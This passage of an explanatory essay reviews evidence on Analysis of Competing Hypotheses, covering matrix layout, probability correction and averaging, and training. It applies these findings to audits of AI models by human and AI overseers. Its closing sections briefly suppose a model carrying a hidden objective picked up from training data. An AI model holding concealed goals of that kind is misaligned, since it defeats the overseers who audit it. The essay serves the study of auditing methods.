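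The layout did not affect how people responded to the credibility of the evidence. In a separate pair of tasks, participants first chose a hypothesis and then saw that much of its support came from weak sources. Between 75% and 78% of those who had chosen the expected hypothesis switched, whichever layout they had.

This is the most direct evidence in the ACH literature about the form of an evidence package, but it comes from a single problem. The study was not preregistered, and its participants were mostly young women with no training as analysts. The appendix prints two of hypothesis B's marks differently in the row version, giving B one more point in favour and one more against. If participants saw those marks, the two versions differed slightly in content as well as layout, although B's balance stayed the same. Most importantly, participants read a finished matrix. An auditor who must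 decide what each reading means could make mistakes that no layout would correct.

The second study in the same paper suggests that experienced readers may not need the change. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who saw the standard layout, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Almost all who weighed both sides changed their answer when the supporting sources turned out to be weak. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence changed theirs, though this group had just nine people.

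### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

In the trial with 50 analysts, simple arithmetic reduced errors more than training did. Mandel and colleagues first corrected each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%. Their method finds the closest set of numbers with the right total, which usually means subtracting the same amount from each:

corrected p = p − (total − 1) / number of hypotheses.

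Suppose the omelette reviewer gives the four hypotheses 50%, 30%, 40% and 40%, in the order of the matrix. These add up to 160%, so the reviewer should subtract 15 points from each, leaving 35%, 15%, 25% and 25%. Dividing each number by the total is simpler and gives 31%, 19%, 25% and 25%.

The correction lowered the analysts' average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and dividing by the total lowered it to 0.13. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the analysts who used ACH and those who didn't. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts lowered the error to 0.09, 61% below the original figure. Most of the gain from averaging came with the first three analysts.

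These gains are less impressive than they look, because averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount. An average tends to be less extreme than the numbers that go into it, and in this task moderate answers scored well. Answering 25% for each tribe, without using any information, would have given an error of 0.135. Reporting the base rates and ignoring all 12 clues would have given 0.095, almost as good as the average of 50 trained professionals. The analysts did contribute some knowledge, since averaging more analysts' estimates steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not.

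Correcting and averaging probabilities take little effort for a company with several reviewers or several runs of an AI overseer, but neither can add an explanation that everyone has missed. If the true cause is a fifth one, such as a fault in the chat software, forcing the four probabilities to add up to 100% makes the reviewer more confident in the wrong list. The reviewer should therefore include "something else" and give it a probability.

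Training can help too, if it teaches people to combine evidence. Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier study in which analysts judged how likely two hypotheses were and then chose between them. Across eight problems, only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had rated more likely. After brief training with diagrams of natural frequencies, 83% did.

### The case for keeping a matrix

Heuer defends ACH partly for its accuracy, but also because the matrix leaves a record that a colleague can check and shows where two people disagree. The manager who must approve the omelette model could see at once that the reviewer had treated the probe score as strong evidence, and could ask why.

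But the record is useful only if it reflects how the analyst reached the verdict. In the British trial, nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix, while none of the 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison showed such a mismatch. However, 15 of the ACH group checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one of the untrained analysts. That check would be valuable in an audit even if the rest of the method were not.

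ACH's defenders also expect it to help people think of more hypotheses. This matters in audits, where AI investigators have seen the right clue and still not thought of the right behaviour. The main trials couldn't test this, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel's review of earlier work describes two small studies of 27 junior engineers in which ACH users did not consistently think of more hypotheses than people using other techniques. Neither of those techniques was designed for testing hypotheses, so the result is weak evidence about how ACH compares with an unstructured search.

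### Matrices for AI overseers

Researchers have begun to build parts of ACH into systems that use language models. In a scenario from *GroundWork* (2026), a language model fills in a matrix for two opposed forecasts about dependence on China for magnets. The matrix shows that most of the evidence fits both forecasts, and that the answer depends on how fast other countries can expand production. Heuer hoped analysts would make this kind of discovery, but the scenario illustrates the system and does not measure whether it improves anyone's judgment.

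*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) uses several AI analysts to find the causes of software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles. Each analyst must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. When analysts using different methods reach the same explanation, the system counts their agreement as corroboration. An audit system could fairly safely adopt the requirement to list contrary evidence. Counting agreement as corroboration is riskier, because copies of one language model reading the same activations may make the same mistakes.

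*Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, gives language models several techniques, including an ACH matrix and arguing against the leading hypothesis. The benchmark is closer to the step that the human trials left out. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies two other gaps in ACH, which leaves the analyst to work out how hypotheses interact and when to commit to one. Both gaps affect the omelette reviewer, since a model could have a hidden objective that it picked up from its training data, and the reviewer needs a threshold such as 9% to turn a probability into a decision.

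The arithmetic of ACH applies to audits whether a human or an AI reads the matrix. A count that ignores base rates will be as misleading about models as it is about tribes, and writing probabilities in the cells avoids much of the problem. Human auditors might do better with hypotheses in rows, but this is only a conjecture. It is weaker still for AI overseers, because a language model receives a table as one long string of text and doesn't scan rows by eye. Putting hypotheses in rows would keep all the evidence about each one together in the string. This might help the model weigh the evidence for and against each hypothesis, or it might lead the model to settle on the first hypothesis before reading about the others.
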